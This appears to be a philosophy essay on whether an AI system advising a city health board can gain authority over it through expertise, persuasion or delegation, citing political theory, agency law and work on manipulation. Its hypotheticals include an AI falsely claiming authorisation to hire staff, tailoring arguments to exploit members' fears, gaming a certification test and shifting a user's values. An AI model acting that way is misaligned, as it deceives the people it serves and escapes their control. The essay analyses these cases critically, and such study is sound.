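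The same reply seems to reduce the doctor on the plane to an adviser, since a passenger who believes him about where to press knows where to press. Viehoff would resist that, because he thinks the doctor's order itself gives the passenger a duty. Whether the doctor has authority or only gives advice doesn't change the patient's chances, but it does affect who could complain if the passenger ignored him out of pride. The patient clearly could, and on Darwall's view so could anyone else on board, since any member of the moral community may blame a wrongdoer. The doctor would have no special complaint of his own. The health board likewise owes it to the residents to heed good advice.

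Star and Delmas defend Raz. They suspect that people side with Darwall because one adult can rarely know what is best for another. If a cookery teacher knew everything about what was best for her student, and the student had good grounds to believe this, they would count her as a practical authority over him. They also consider a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and gives you a life-changing directive. The stranger seems to have no authority, whereas a life coach you had hired might. Star and Delmas attribute this difference to well-grounded trust, though Darwall could attribute it to the contract.

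A case with trust but no contract would distinguish these explanations. Suppose a supplier publishes a thoroughly audited record of its system's choices, then sends a recommendation to a city that never asked for one. The city would have good grounds to trust the recommendation and might be reckless to ignore it, but the supplier still could not demand that the city obey. The right to demand obedience seems to come from a contract or some other undertaking. Star and Delmas use "practical authority" more broadly, for whatever has normative authority over action, and are willing to think that even an alarm clock might have it. In that sense the AI system could have authority over the board, but that would not give it the power to bind the city's finance office.

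### Recognising the better judge

Raz holds that an authority is legitimate only if people are able to know that it is. Without this condition, a system that happened to be excellent would have authority over a board with no evidence of its excellence. It is unclear how much the condition requires. Kirby, in *The Service Conception* (2017), finds it hard to tell whether Raz also assumes that people must actually and reliably believe that the authority meets his tests. A board that had never opened the trial report would not have such a belief. According to Star and Delmas, if the condition is too weak, it is implausible that the person claiming authority has any practical authority, and if it is too strong, she has only epistemic authority.

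Placani doubts that people can always satisfy the condition. A member might follow the AI system because doing so improves her chances of choosing well, without believing it has a right to her obedience. She might also find no common scale for comparing the value of better decisions with the value of the city deciding for itself, so she couldn't tell whether Raz's independence condition held. It may sometimes be vague whether a decision improved matters, for example if vaccination helped children while the lack of screening harmed their grandparents.

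Viehoff makes recognition the basis of his case against rule by experts. He thinks the only plausible argument for a duty to obey an expert is that her reliability compensates for other people's unreliability. This works only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the original question, and by a large enough margin to allow for her mistakes. Suppose two AI systems compete for the board's trust, one that chooses correctly 80 times in 100 and one that does so only 20 times. If the board picks the better system with probability p, the number of correct choices it can expect out of 100 is

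80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

This exceeds the board's own score of 60 only if p is greater than two-thirds. If the board judges systems as well as it judges programmes, so that p = 0.6, it can expect only 56 and would do better on its own.

People can judge some kinds of expertise by results. Viehoff can't make shoes, but he can tell a good shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, and people who disagree about medicine can agree about which doctor cures more patients. Moral expertise can't be tested this way, because people have to check someone's past moral judgements against their own considered moral views, and they disagree about those even after careful thought. More time or money for checking would not remove this problem.

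It also affects the ten-year trial, which used the members' own later verdicts as its standard. A member who cares most about deaths might conclude that the system chose correctly 90 times in 100. Another, who cares more about waiting times, might score it at 50 and a rival system at 85. The two members could each have good reason to defer to a different system, but the city can have only one health programme. Viehoff calls this a failure of convergence. An expert whom only some citizens have reason to obey has no general authority over their community. Signs of good judgement that everyone can see, such as a lack of bias, don't solve the problem, because too many candidates have them.

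People can benefit from an expert without recognising her as one, as when a child obeys her mother simply because she is her mother. Similarly, a city's residents might get into the habit of following whichever system had a state certificate. Viehoff doubts that such habits would stay useful in politics, because people who want power would try to acquire the marks of expertise without the expertise. For instance, a supplier could train its system to pass the certification test, and residents who had never asked what the certificate was for would be slow to notice that it no longer indicated expertise.

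Expertise can still be a reason to appoint someone to a position whose authority comes from another source. Viehoff distinguishes this from a duty to obey experts because they are experts. If a city wrongly passes over the best candidate for chief medical officer, the powers of the job still belong to the weaker candidate it appointed. Being the best doesn't entitle anyone to the post either. Viehoff says an expert may deserve recognition, but it could be a Nobel Prize, money or a framed note of congratulations. The AI system's record might therefore be an excellent reason for the board to delegate some decisions to it, but the system would have no right to make them until the board did so.

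### Knowledge of means and the choice of ends

The doctor on the plane knew how to save the patient, but he did not have to be good at judging whether the passenger had a duty to help. His orders applied because the passenger already had that duty. Viehoff adds the case of a government's chief scientist. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, and obeying her directives is the best way to fulfil it, she may have authority over how they do so. Political authorities usually also claim the authority to decide which aims to pursue and what to give up when aims conflict.

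If the health board's members set the tradeoff weight on lives at 0.6, they can check whether the system's scores for each programme were accurate, and a record of accurate scores would give them strong reason to trust the next set. But that record would not support the choice of weight, which research can't determine. Someone who says that the system "demonstrably chooses better" may have shown only that it predicts better or serves given aims better. The scores are rarely completely separate from value judgements, since deciding how to score a programme can involve them, but the distinction between scores and weight is clear enough to show the limits of what an ordinary performance record can establish.

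If there are moral facts, one weight might be better than another, and an AI system might know which. That would answer anyone who says that choosing ends is a matter of taste, but not Estlund or Viehoff, who both grant that there are moral truths and that some people know them better than others. It would also still be difficult to recognise the better moral judge.

A system that knew all the moral facts would also know who had the right to decide, and it might know that it lacked that right. Star and Delmas similarly argue that an all-knowing teacher would often know that her student should make his own decision, because running one's own life is part of what makes it go well. Her wisest directive might be "Be yourself!" If the moral facts include a city's right to choose its own priorities, a system that knew them all would have a reason to leave the choice to the city.

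Refusing to let the AI system decide might be seriously wrong if everyone could verify that it judged ends far better than people did, and that thousands would die if people went on deciding. Estlund allows that wrongly refusing to consent can sometimes establish authority as if the person had consented. He calls this normative consent and uses it to defend democracy, but a defender of the AI system could use it too. However, the benefits would have to be apparent to all qualified points of view, and no existing test of moral judgement comes close to making them so. The argument also relies on a moral claim about when people may refuse, which the system's knowledge of vaccines or even of ethics does not supply.

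### Three questions about power

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise, efficiency or fairness. They use three questions from Lazar's work to distinguish legitimacy from these other qualities. The "what" question is whether someone uses power for acceptable ends. The "how" question is whether they use it properly, for instance by treating people consistently, explaining decisions and letting people contest them. The "who" question is what entitles this particular person or body to have the power.

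The health board's AI system could do very well on the first two questions. It could aim at preventing deaths, apply the same published weight to every district and give residents a way to object. For the "who" question, Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a magistrate, Smith, and another man, Joe, and ask why Smith rather than Joe is entitled to set bail. Suppose Joe sits in the public gallery every day and predicts better than Smith which defendants will return for trial. The court might be wise to hire him, but until it does, no jailer should release anyone because Joe says so.

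Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the question of who should have power comes before the question of how to use it fairly. People who debate only how to make a system fair tacitly accept that its operator should have the power. The developer of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, gained influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. A more accurate version might keep fewer harmless people in jail, but that would not explain why a private company should have a say in who goes there.

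On this view, a use of AI needs new authorisation when automation gives power to a new party or changes the power that someone already has. An employer who is already entitled to choose between applicants needs no new authorisation to use software to help. If the AI system only predicts hospital admissions, the health board's existing powers probably cover its use. But if the supplier also decides how to weigh lives against waiting times, a company is making city policy without authorisation from any resident.

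Stone and Mittelstadt do not think one method of authorisation suits every case. Consent often fails because people don't understand the systems and can't avoid them. A resident can hardly opt out of her city's health priorities. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. For example, the city's elected council could vote to let a supplier set the weight for two years, while keeping the right to overrule it. The system's record would then be a good reason to choose that supplier over its competitors.

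## Whether people who have been persuaded have handed over authority

The members of the health board heard the AI system's case for vaccination, found it convincing and freely voted for vaccination. A defender of the system might say that the board's agreement gives the system authority to set the board's goals, even if it didn't form those goals and doesn't know better than the board. Agreement won by deceit or pressure would be easy to dismiss, so the case considered here is one in which every figure was accurate and every argument honest.

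### Three things the board could agree to

In May the board resolved to fund the vaccination programme. It could also have adopted a policy, such as "We will normally fund the programme that the system ranks highest." Or it could have delegated the choice: "For the next two years the system will choose the programme, up to 2 million a year, and the finance office will pay on its instruction." If the system recommended screening the following January, before the board had met, the finance office could pay for it only if the board had delegated the choice.

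| What the board has done | Effect of the January recommendation |
|---|---|
| Adopted the goal of vaccination | None until the board votes |
| Adopted a policy of following the system | The members' own rule favours screening, but the finance office waits for their vote |
| Delegated the choice | The finance office has a duty to pay for screening |

The board uses its own authority when it adopts a goal, no matter who suggested it. A policy of following the system's recommendations is like a diner's habit of ordering whatever the waiter recommends. The habit saves time, but the waiter can't charge him for a dish until he orders it. If the members ignored their policy, residents might accuse them of inconsistency, but the members would not have violated any right of the system's. Only delegation gives the system the power to create a duty for the finance office, which it lacked before.

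A policy that made the payment automatic would be a delegation, whatever the board called it.

### What it takes to hand over authority

The case against the defender runs as follows:

1. A body's authority over a matter passes to someone else only through an act that it means, and that others can understand, as passing the authority on. The body must be entitled to do this, and the act must settle who receives the authority and what it covers.
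2. Finding an argument convincing is not such an act, and neither is voting for its conclusion.
3. So the board did not hand over its authority when the system persuaded it.

Each condition rules out a familiar way of failing to hand over authority. A chair who jokes that the board should let the machine decide doesn't intend to hand over anything. A clerk might intend to, but the authority isn't his to give. A motion to "leave it to the experts" doesn't specify who receives the authority. A motion to "let the system do more" doesn't specify what the system may do.

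People don't usually choose whether an argument convinces them. They do choose how to vote, but this motion was about vaccination, not the system's authority. If the vote had also given the system authority, it would be unclear whether the system now had the final say over the vaccination programme, next year's money, or damp housing, which it had also ranked. Similarly, a judge may adopt a barrister's argument almost word for word, but the order is still the judge's, and the barrister can't amend it.

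This argument shows only that persuasion transferred no authority. Estlund (2005) points out in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* that something else may establish authority where consent has not.

### Whether the board disobeys anyone by changing its mind

Suppose in June the board reads a new study and moves the money to screening, while the system still recommends vaccination. The board does not seem to have disobeyed anyone, though it may have acted rashly and may owe compensation to any nurses it has already hired. Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that to claim authority is to claim "the right to be obeyed". If the board can reverse its decision without disobeying the system, the system had no authority over that decision.

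The test needs more care if the board has delegated the choice to the system. The board could still revoke the delegation without disobeying the system, because it would be using a power it had kept. But a finance officer who refused to pay while the delegation was in force would be disobeying a binding instruction. The delegation would therefore give the system authority over the finance office but not over the board. After the May vote, the system has no authority over either.

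Feeling disobedient is weak evidence that a person has handed over authority. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked Claude for permission to sleep. One of them might have felt guilty about going to bed without it, but she would still have had no duty to ask.

### Habit and implied consent

People often consent without a formal resolution. Imagine that the board has approved the system's top choice at twelve meetings in a row. The clerk now types the minutes before each meeting, and the finance office prepares the payment as soon as the ranking arrives. Someone might conclude that the board has, by its conduct, delegated the decision.

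In the law of agency, which covers agents who act on behalf of others, called principals, conduct can create authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act, based on what the principal has conveyed to her. The New York State Bar Association (2020) counts acquiescence as one way to convey this.

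But the principal has to acquiesce in something the agent does on its behalf. If the system had sent payment orders itself for a year, and the board had seen them in every monthly statement without objecting, the board would have let it act. Here, though, the board approved twelve recommendations, and each time its members used their own power and no money moved until they voted. If anything, the record suggests that everyone thought the board's vote was necessary.

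Some political philosophers have stretched implied consent much further, for instance by treating anyone who stays in a country as having agreed to obey its government. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, observes that such expansions have seemed untrue to the core idea of willing consent. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, focuses instead on actions that a society's conventions treat as consent, such as signing an agreement, swearing allegiance or voting in an election. Motives matter less on his account, because signing out of self-interest still counts as consent.

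The board could also make silence count as consent by resolving that every recommendation takes effect unless a member objects within seven days. But it would have delegated the power when it passed that rule.

### When other people think the system is in charge

Outsiders may believe that the board has delegated a decision when it hasn't. Suppose the AI system writes to a nursing agency, falsely claims that the board has authorised it to hire forty vaccinators, and places an order. The agency then turns down other work to supply them.

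Courts have dealt with such cases since the nineteenth century through the doctrine of apparent authority. Barnes (2021) quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who explained in 1891 that the public's belief in an agent's powers follows from "the principal's own conduct in employing an agent". The American Law Institute requires that the outsider reasonably believe the agent has authority, and that the belief be traceable to something the principal has conveyed. An agent can't create apparent authority by its own actions, because a belief binding the principal must rest on what the principal said or did, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials.

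The system's claim alone would therefore not bind the board. The result would change if the board had introduced the system to suppliers as its recruitment officer and paid for the system's last three orders. The agency could then rely on the board's conduct, even if the board had privately forbidden the system to hire anyone. The board could also be liable if it knew that the agency believed the claim and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Apparent authority can continue after the board revokes the system's authority, if the agency has no reason to know of the revocation.

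An agent that relies on merely apparent authority still does wrong, because agents have a duty to stay within the authority they were actually given. The board might have to pay for the nurses, but it could still object to the order. Apparent authority protects the nursing agency but gives the agent no right to direct the principal. An AI system would gain no authority over the board even if it convinced every supplier in the city that it was in charge.

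These rules apply to AI systems only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The analogy is still useful because courts have had to decide, in ordinary commercial disputes, whether someone can acquire authority just by persuading people that she has it.

### Whether public recognition is enough

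A sociologist might find this too legalistic. People accepted many kings and village elders as rightful rulers without ever delegating authority to them. If a city's residents came to regard the AI system as the rightful judge of health priorities, it would seem to have the same kind of legitimacy.

This is legitimacy in Max Weber's sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls descriptive. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) defines it as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that whoever holds that power exercises it rightfully.

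Abiri doesn't think AI systems have earned legitimacy by working well. Social media companies gave people many more ways to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should control online speech. Meta set up an Oversight Board that resembles a court and publishes reasoned opinions on disputed posts. Abiri argues that such procedures can legitimate how a company moderates speech, but can't justify the company having so much power over it.

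A more persuasive system might win the recognition that these companies lacked. Abiri cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents in China regard policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. An AI system with official-looking rules and an appeals page might likewise seem more legitimate to the city's residents, even if no one had authorised it.

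Beetham rejects the idea that legitimacy consists in belief, although Abiri cites him in support of it. Beetham calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If belief were enough, he argues, rulers could get legitimacy through public relations, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor publicity, not because of how they ruled. On Beetham's account, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, the powerful and their subordinates share beliefs that can justify those rules, and the subordinates have shown their consent through actions.

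Suppose a survey finds that 80 per cent of residents want the system to set the city's priorities. By Beetham's criteria the system would still lack legitimacy, because the law gives that job to the board and the residents have only answered a survey. But if the residents' beliefs no longer support the board's position, the board's legitimacy is weak, and the city council has a reason to reconsider the arrangement. After an election fought on the issue, the council might give the job to the system, which could then meet all three criteria. The system would have persuaded people to authorise it, but persuasion without that authorisation would not have been enough. Beetham offers his criteria as social science, so meeting them would not settle whether the new arrangement was morally justified.

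### Acceptance that the system itself produced

People's acceptance of a power can be suspect if that same power taught them to accept it. In "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory" (reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that a state owes a justification to everyone over whom it claims authority, but that their acceptance of the justification does not count if it is "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". For example, a government that forces every child to attend schools that teach loyalty to it can't use the resulting loyalty to prove that it is rightful.

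Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads this as a rule against circular justification. The pupils believe the system is just because their instructors told them so, and they trust the instructors because the system gave the instructors their position. Aytac quotes Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*, which argues that if someone discovers she accepts a moral claim only because of another's power, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

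As Williams states it, the principle doesn't cover the health board, because the AI system coerced nobody. He says that the power to justify may itself be a power, but is not merely the power to coerce. Dropping the word "coercive" would make the principle too broad. An election candidate uses her power of persuasion to get people to accept her authority, and nobody thinks this disqualifies their votes.

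Aytac's reading suggests a better way to extend the principle, by asking whether people had grounds for accepting the system's power that didn't depend on trusting the system. Members who had read an independent audit of its ten-year trial would have such grounds. Members who knew about the trial only from the system's own report would be taking its word for its own reliability, so their acceptance would be circular even if the report were entirely true. Many cases would fall in between, such as a member who checks the report against news articles the system selected for her. Williams admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" a power.

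Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes Williams's test as whether people would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they had not been subject to force. For persuasion, one could ask whether the members would still have agreed if a junior nurse had presented the same arguments, or if they had spent a week hearing replies. Agreement that rests on good arguments should usually survive both changes. Some agreement might not, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when the systems were limited to roughly human length and speed in their writing.

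People whose acceptance fails such a test are not necessarily victims of domination. Aytac describes people who accept a state's justification because its power over others has become part of their social identity. They are biased, but the state is not coercing them. Residents of a district that the AI system favours might defend the system out of a similar loyalty. Nobody would have oppressed them, but their support would be weak evidence that the system deserved power.

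### Persuading the board to delegate

The hardest case is a system that argues for its own appointment. It might present its record accurately, list its mistakes and argue that fewer people would die if it chose the programmes. If the members check the figures, agree and delegate the choice to it for two years, persuasion has led to authority.

The authority still comes from the board's resolution. If every member had been convinced but too few had turned up for a valid vote, the system would have no power to choose. If the members had passed the same resolution because they were tired of long meetings, the system would have the same power it has now.

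The system's power depends on what the board has granted. Open Casebook gives the example of someone who asks another person to repair her car's brakes. She needn't authorise each turn of the wrench, but her request doesn't extend to opening a laboratory for new braking technology. Similarly, a system that may choose between three programmes may presumably ask for the hospital data it needs. It may not choose how much weight to give lives unless the board has granted that too, because that choice means deciding what the programmes are for.

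A supplier that argues for delegation may also have money at stake. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can consent to an agent's conflict of interest, but the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts it should know would affect the principal's judgement. The principal must consent to a specific act or a foreseeable type of act. By that standard, a supplier that knew its system overlooked loneliness would have to tell the board before the vote, and the board's consent to "whatever the system thinks best" would be too vague.

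The board should also be able to end the arrangement. The Institute's rules let a principal revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. If the board had promised never to revoke the delegation, it might owe the supplier compensation, but the revocation would still take effect once the supplier had notice of it. The main exception is a power given as security. For example, a borrower who lets her lender sell some of her shares if she defaults can't normally cancel that power when she misses a payment. But that power protects the lender's claim to the money, and a supplier has no comparable claim to the city's health priorities.

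Whether anyone can permanently give up the power to decide is a moral question too. Estlund notes that if consent were valid whenever it expressed a person's real will, people could consent to become slaves. Most major consent theorists have avoided this result by holding that some rights are inalienable. If the board delegated its power permanently, it would give up its successors' choices as well as its own. This would go further than signing a thirty-year lease on a hospital, which also binds later boards but settles one matter on known terms. A permanent delegation would let the system settle matters that nobody has yet thought of.

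The law does not allow anyone to delegate certain acts, and if an agent performs one of them, the principal has not performed it. A witness, for instance, can't send a colleague to swear an oath for her. The board is also acting for the city, so its position is roughly that of an agent who wants to appoint a subagent. The Institute allows this only if the agent has authority to do so, and the agent remains responsible for what the subagent does.

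Locke argued in the second of his *Two Treatises* that a legislature can't transfer its power to make laws, because the people delegated that power to it. Modern legislatures don't follow this strictly, since they let agencies write detailed rules. But the board could delegate its powers only if the law that set it up allowed it to. If that law let it delegate the scheduling of clinics but not the choice of priorities, even a unanimous vote would not give the system power over priorities.

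Someone must also answer for the results, and the board can't sue or discipline a computer program. A board that "delegates to the system" may really have made a rule that the finance office must pay for whatever the system ranks first, in which case the board is answerable for the rule. Similarly, drivers have to stop at a red light because a public body made that rule, and nobody thinks the light itself has authority over them. But unlike the engineers, who know when a light will turn red, the board can't predict the system's rankings, so it needs a named official or company who has to explain each choice and correct mistakes.

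Abiri proposes that public bodies adopt rules for important AI systems, including the tradeoffs the systems should make, publish their reasons, and review the rules on a schedule. People affected by a decision could ask for an impartial review, and the provider could not choose which cases the reviewers heard or withhold the records they needed. In the health board's city, the council might set the weight on lives at 0.6 in a public vote and let the system apply it. A resident whose district lost its clinic could then challenge the result. Abiri intends these arrangements to make public recognition more likely, but they would also limit the system's power and make someone answerable for its use.

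### When refusing to delegate would be wrong

If the board refuses to delegate when it ought to, then on Estlund's theory of normative consent it might be under the system's authority as if it had agreed. On the usual view, consent is void in some circumstances, such as when someone gives it at gunpoint, but a refusal is effective whatever the reasons for it. Estlund begins by asking why a refusal should never be void.

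In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund finds it implausible that Joe could escape her authority just by being despicable. He also thinks Joe's duty to obey her can hold even when she is wrong. If she sends him for bandages, and he correctly believes that it would be wiser to secure fresh water first, he should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high.

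Many wrongful refusals remain effective. If a man refuses to lend his car to a friend who has often lent him hers, he may be acting badly, but she still may not take it. A refusal of sex is effective even if it breaks a promise. By contrast, a man who never lets his flatmate listen to the stereo eventually loses his veto. Estlund admits he has no general criterion for which wrongful refusals are effective, but he points out that voiding a refusal of authority only creates a duty to obey, and doesn't permit anyone to touch a person or take her property.

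The value of a goal isn't enough to make it wrong to refuse to help. In another of Estlund's examples, a temple to the true god might be immensely valuable, but its builders could not command other people to help. So a defender of the AI system can't show that the board's refusal is wrong and void, and that the system has authority without a vote, just by arguing that the refusal will cost lives. The board also has weeks to decide, unlike Joe. It can read the recommendation, correct it and adopt it by an ordinary vote, saving the same lives without giving the system any power. A member who notices that the ranking left out the evening cancer van should say so at once, whereas Joe should probably keep his views about water until later.

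Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, objects to the theory itself. He argues that Estlund's cases involve a duty to complete an urgent task. That duty may require people to follow a leader but not to consent to her authority, so they would have reason to obey only orders that are relevant to the task. Estlund could reply that Joe should fetch the bandages even though water is more important. But arguing might delay the rescue more than the mistake does, which would explain Joe's duty without giving the flight attendant any authority.

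Even if Estlund is right, the board does no wrong by refusing to grant something it has no right to grant. If the law forbids it to delegate the city's priorities, there is no wrongful refusal to void. Where someone ought to consent, the resulting authority should be no wider than the consent she ought to have given. Suppose the system detects poison in the city's water and tells the engineer on duty to close a valve, and nobody can reach the board. She would be wrong to refuse, and on Estlund's view she might have to obey even if she would have chosen a different valve. Once the board could meet, she would take her instructions from the board again.

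## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

So far, the AI system has persuaded the health board with accurate figures and honest arguments. Suppose instead that it had worked out from past minutes which members most feared blame for a child's death, and sent each of them a version of its case that played on that fear. The board would still have the right to decide, but its members would hardly have been using that right, because the system would have exploited their fears instead of giving them reasons to assess.

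Even honest persuasion gives the persuader no authority, so manipulation doesn't either. Manipulation matters because people can keep the right to decide while someone else, in effect, exercises it. It also casts doubt on whatever they agree to as a result, including a resolution to delegate decisions to the system. A member who objected on these grounds would have to say how manipulation differs from persuasion, which philosophers disagree about.

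### Four accounts and three hard cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, describes Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and won't use force. He might charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, though it is hard to see what nagging and exaggeration have in common.

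One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking would count, if such advertisements worked. None of Irving's tactics would, because Tonya can think about all of them. A looser version treats any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. That includes too much, since a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs or a smart suit at a job interview may influence people without telling them anything new or manipulating them.

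Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits many online tricks, but it doesn't fit a teenager who nags her parents for a phone, because she hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

A third account treats manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Iago does all this to Othello. But teenagers can press a friend to smoke without tricking him. Their tactics better fit a fourth account, which treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because refusing would upset his doctor.

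Three versions of the AI system's report to the health board are harder to classify. The first contains only true sentences, but it gives nine facts in favour of vaccination and never mentions the evening cancer van. In the second, the system tells the chair that few cities have had such a far-sighted leader and that she will surely see the case for vaccination. The third contains the warning that "every three months, a toddler in this city dies of an infection that vaccination would have prevented". This is accurate on the figures used earlier, since vaccination would prevent four such deaths a year.

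| Account | True but one-sided brief | Flattery | Frightening but accurate statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict version) | No, because members think about what they read | No, unless it works on the chair without any thought | No, because members can think about the risk |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if members can't easily find out what is missing | Only if the chair doesn't notice it | The fear is obvious, but the choice of wording may not be |
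| Trickery | Yes, if it leaves a false overall impression | Yes, if pride in her foresight affects her vote | Only if the fear is out of proportion |
| Pressure | No | Only if she feels she must live up to it | Only if it comes with a threat of blame |

The trickery account gives the most useful verdicts here because the board can use it to decide what to check. The statistic about toddlers is true, but screening would prevent twenty deaths a year, or one about every eighteen days. If the report gives only the children's deaths as one every so many days, the members' fear will be a poor guide to which programme saves more lives. Printing both figures in the same form would fix this without hiding anything frightening.

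Advocates of the trickery account disagree about whether the manipulator must think a state of mind is faulty or whether it must actually be faulty. The first version is hard to apply to an AI system, since it may be impossible to say what the system regards as a bad reason. Michael Klenk avoids some of this difficulty by defining manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals good reasons to them. A developer who trained a system only to win votes, and never checked how it won them, would fit that definition even without intending to deceive anyone.

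Some slant may be unavoidable in advice, but that doesn't make every slant acceptable. A surgeon describing an operation has to say first either that 90 per cent of patients survive or that 10 per cent die, and the order may affect the patient's choice. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded underground train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the AI system has to put one programme first in its report, but this doesn't justify picking the order that best exploits the members' weaknesses.

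Recent books treat the variety of manipulative tactics in opposite ways. Robert Noggle (2025) argues that they all induce a mistake, either a faulty state of mind, as in trickery, or an act against one's own better judgement, as in pressure. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks no definition will succeed, because manipulation is whatever resembles operating a person like a mechanism, and that resemblance has no sharp boundary. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since it includes small kindnesses such as soothing a nervous guest. Anne Barnhill suggests that practical ethics can often do without a definition by asking which feature of the influence people object to and whether that feature is a problem. The board could take her advice, since the members would have voted without knowing about the van whether or not the one-sided brief was manipulation.

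### Consent that a court can set aside

English courts have had to judge such cases for more than two centuries without an agreed definition. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court may set aside a gift, loan or sale because of how someone obtained a person's agreement to it. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords decided a group of appeals, mostly about wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls explained that a court asks "how the intention was produced", a phrase from a judgment of 1807. He said influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will", and he thought it was impossible to be more precise.

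Undue influence takes two broad forms. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other arises from a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without open persuasion. In an 1881 case, a father short of money got his children to pledge property they were due to inherit as security for his mortgages. There was no direct evidence of pressure, but the children were still partly under his control and knew little of business. The court required the father, who never appeared, to show that he had treated them fairly.

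A person who claims undue influence normally has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, a court will normally infer undue influence unless he gives a satisfactory one. She has to show both, and Lord Nicholls said it would be absurd to presume that every child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. In some relationships, including those between solicitor and client and between doctor and patient, the law presumes that one party had influence over the other, so the claimant doesn't have to prove trust.

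Unlike a rule against bad bargains or ignorance, the doctrine can apply to a transaction that didn't harm the person, though such cases seldom arise, or to one she fully understood. Lord Nicholls pointed out that someone can fully understand what a large gift involves and still be acting under another's influence, so advice from an independent solicitor doesn't always solve the problem.

The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) shows the harm such influence can do. When Catherine Waller-Edwards began a relationship with a builder in 2011, she was emotionally vulnerable. She owned a mortgage-free house worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was still building, which already secured one of his debts. They later remortgaged it, and £142,000 of the loan went to his former wife. By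 the end of the relationship, her savings were gone, and she couldn't afford the payments on a house whose mortgage terms forbade her to live in it. The trial judge found that she had entered into all these transactions under his undue influence.

The Supreme Court had to decide when a lender should have suspected this. The bank didn't know about the payment to the former wife, but it knew that £39,500 would pay off the builder's own car loan and credit card. The court held that a lender is on inquiry whenever one partner in a non-commercial relationship appears to be guaranteeing more than a trivial amount of the other's debt. The lender must then take steps to make sure the guaranteeing partner understands the risk, or it may lose its rights against that partner even though it acted in good faith.

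The reasoning in these cases is easy to apply to an AI adviser, though the cases didn't concern AI systems or the votes of public boards. Suppose a widow has let an AI assistant manage her money for six years, and on its suggestion she gives most of her savings to the company that runs it. She trusted the assistant and the gift calls for an explanation, so it would be reasonable to make the company show that she decided freely. A board member's vote for vaccination doesn't call for an explanation merely because she trusts the AI system, but it might if the system's supplier owned a vaccine company.

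When a court sets aside a transaction for undue influence, the person who exerted it gains no right to decide for the victim. The widow could get her money back and choose what to do with it. But a court can't restore someone's earlier goals. If the assistant had made the widow devoted to the company's cause, she might not want the money back.

### Which values should judge a change of values

Once influence has changed a person's values, it is unclear which values should determine whether the change was good for her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. Developers commonly train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number that scores how well outcomes suit somebody's preferences, and treat those preferences as fixed. In the paper's model, preferences can change, including through the AI system's influence.

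At each step the world is in some state s, the person is in some cognitive state θ, and the system takes an action a. The cognitive state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. The action can alter both states. If the world moves from s to s′, the step scores

R_θ(s, a, s′)

The subscript causes the difficulty, because the same step can score differently depending on which θ judges it.

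Suppose an assistant plans a retired nurse's week. If the assistant leaves her values alone, she spends the week with her grandchildren, which scores 5 by those values. The assistant could instead gradually bring her to care mainly about online card tournaments. Her week would then score 1 by her old values and 8 by her new ones.

The change leaves her 4 points worse off by her old values, but 3 points better off if each week counts at the score she would give it at the end. Whether she benefits depends on which standard the assistant's designer has chosen, even when everyone agrees about what happened during the week.

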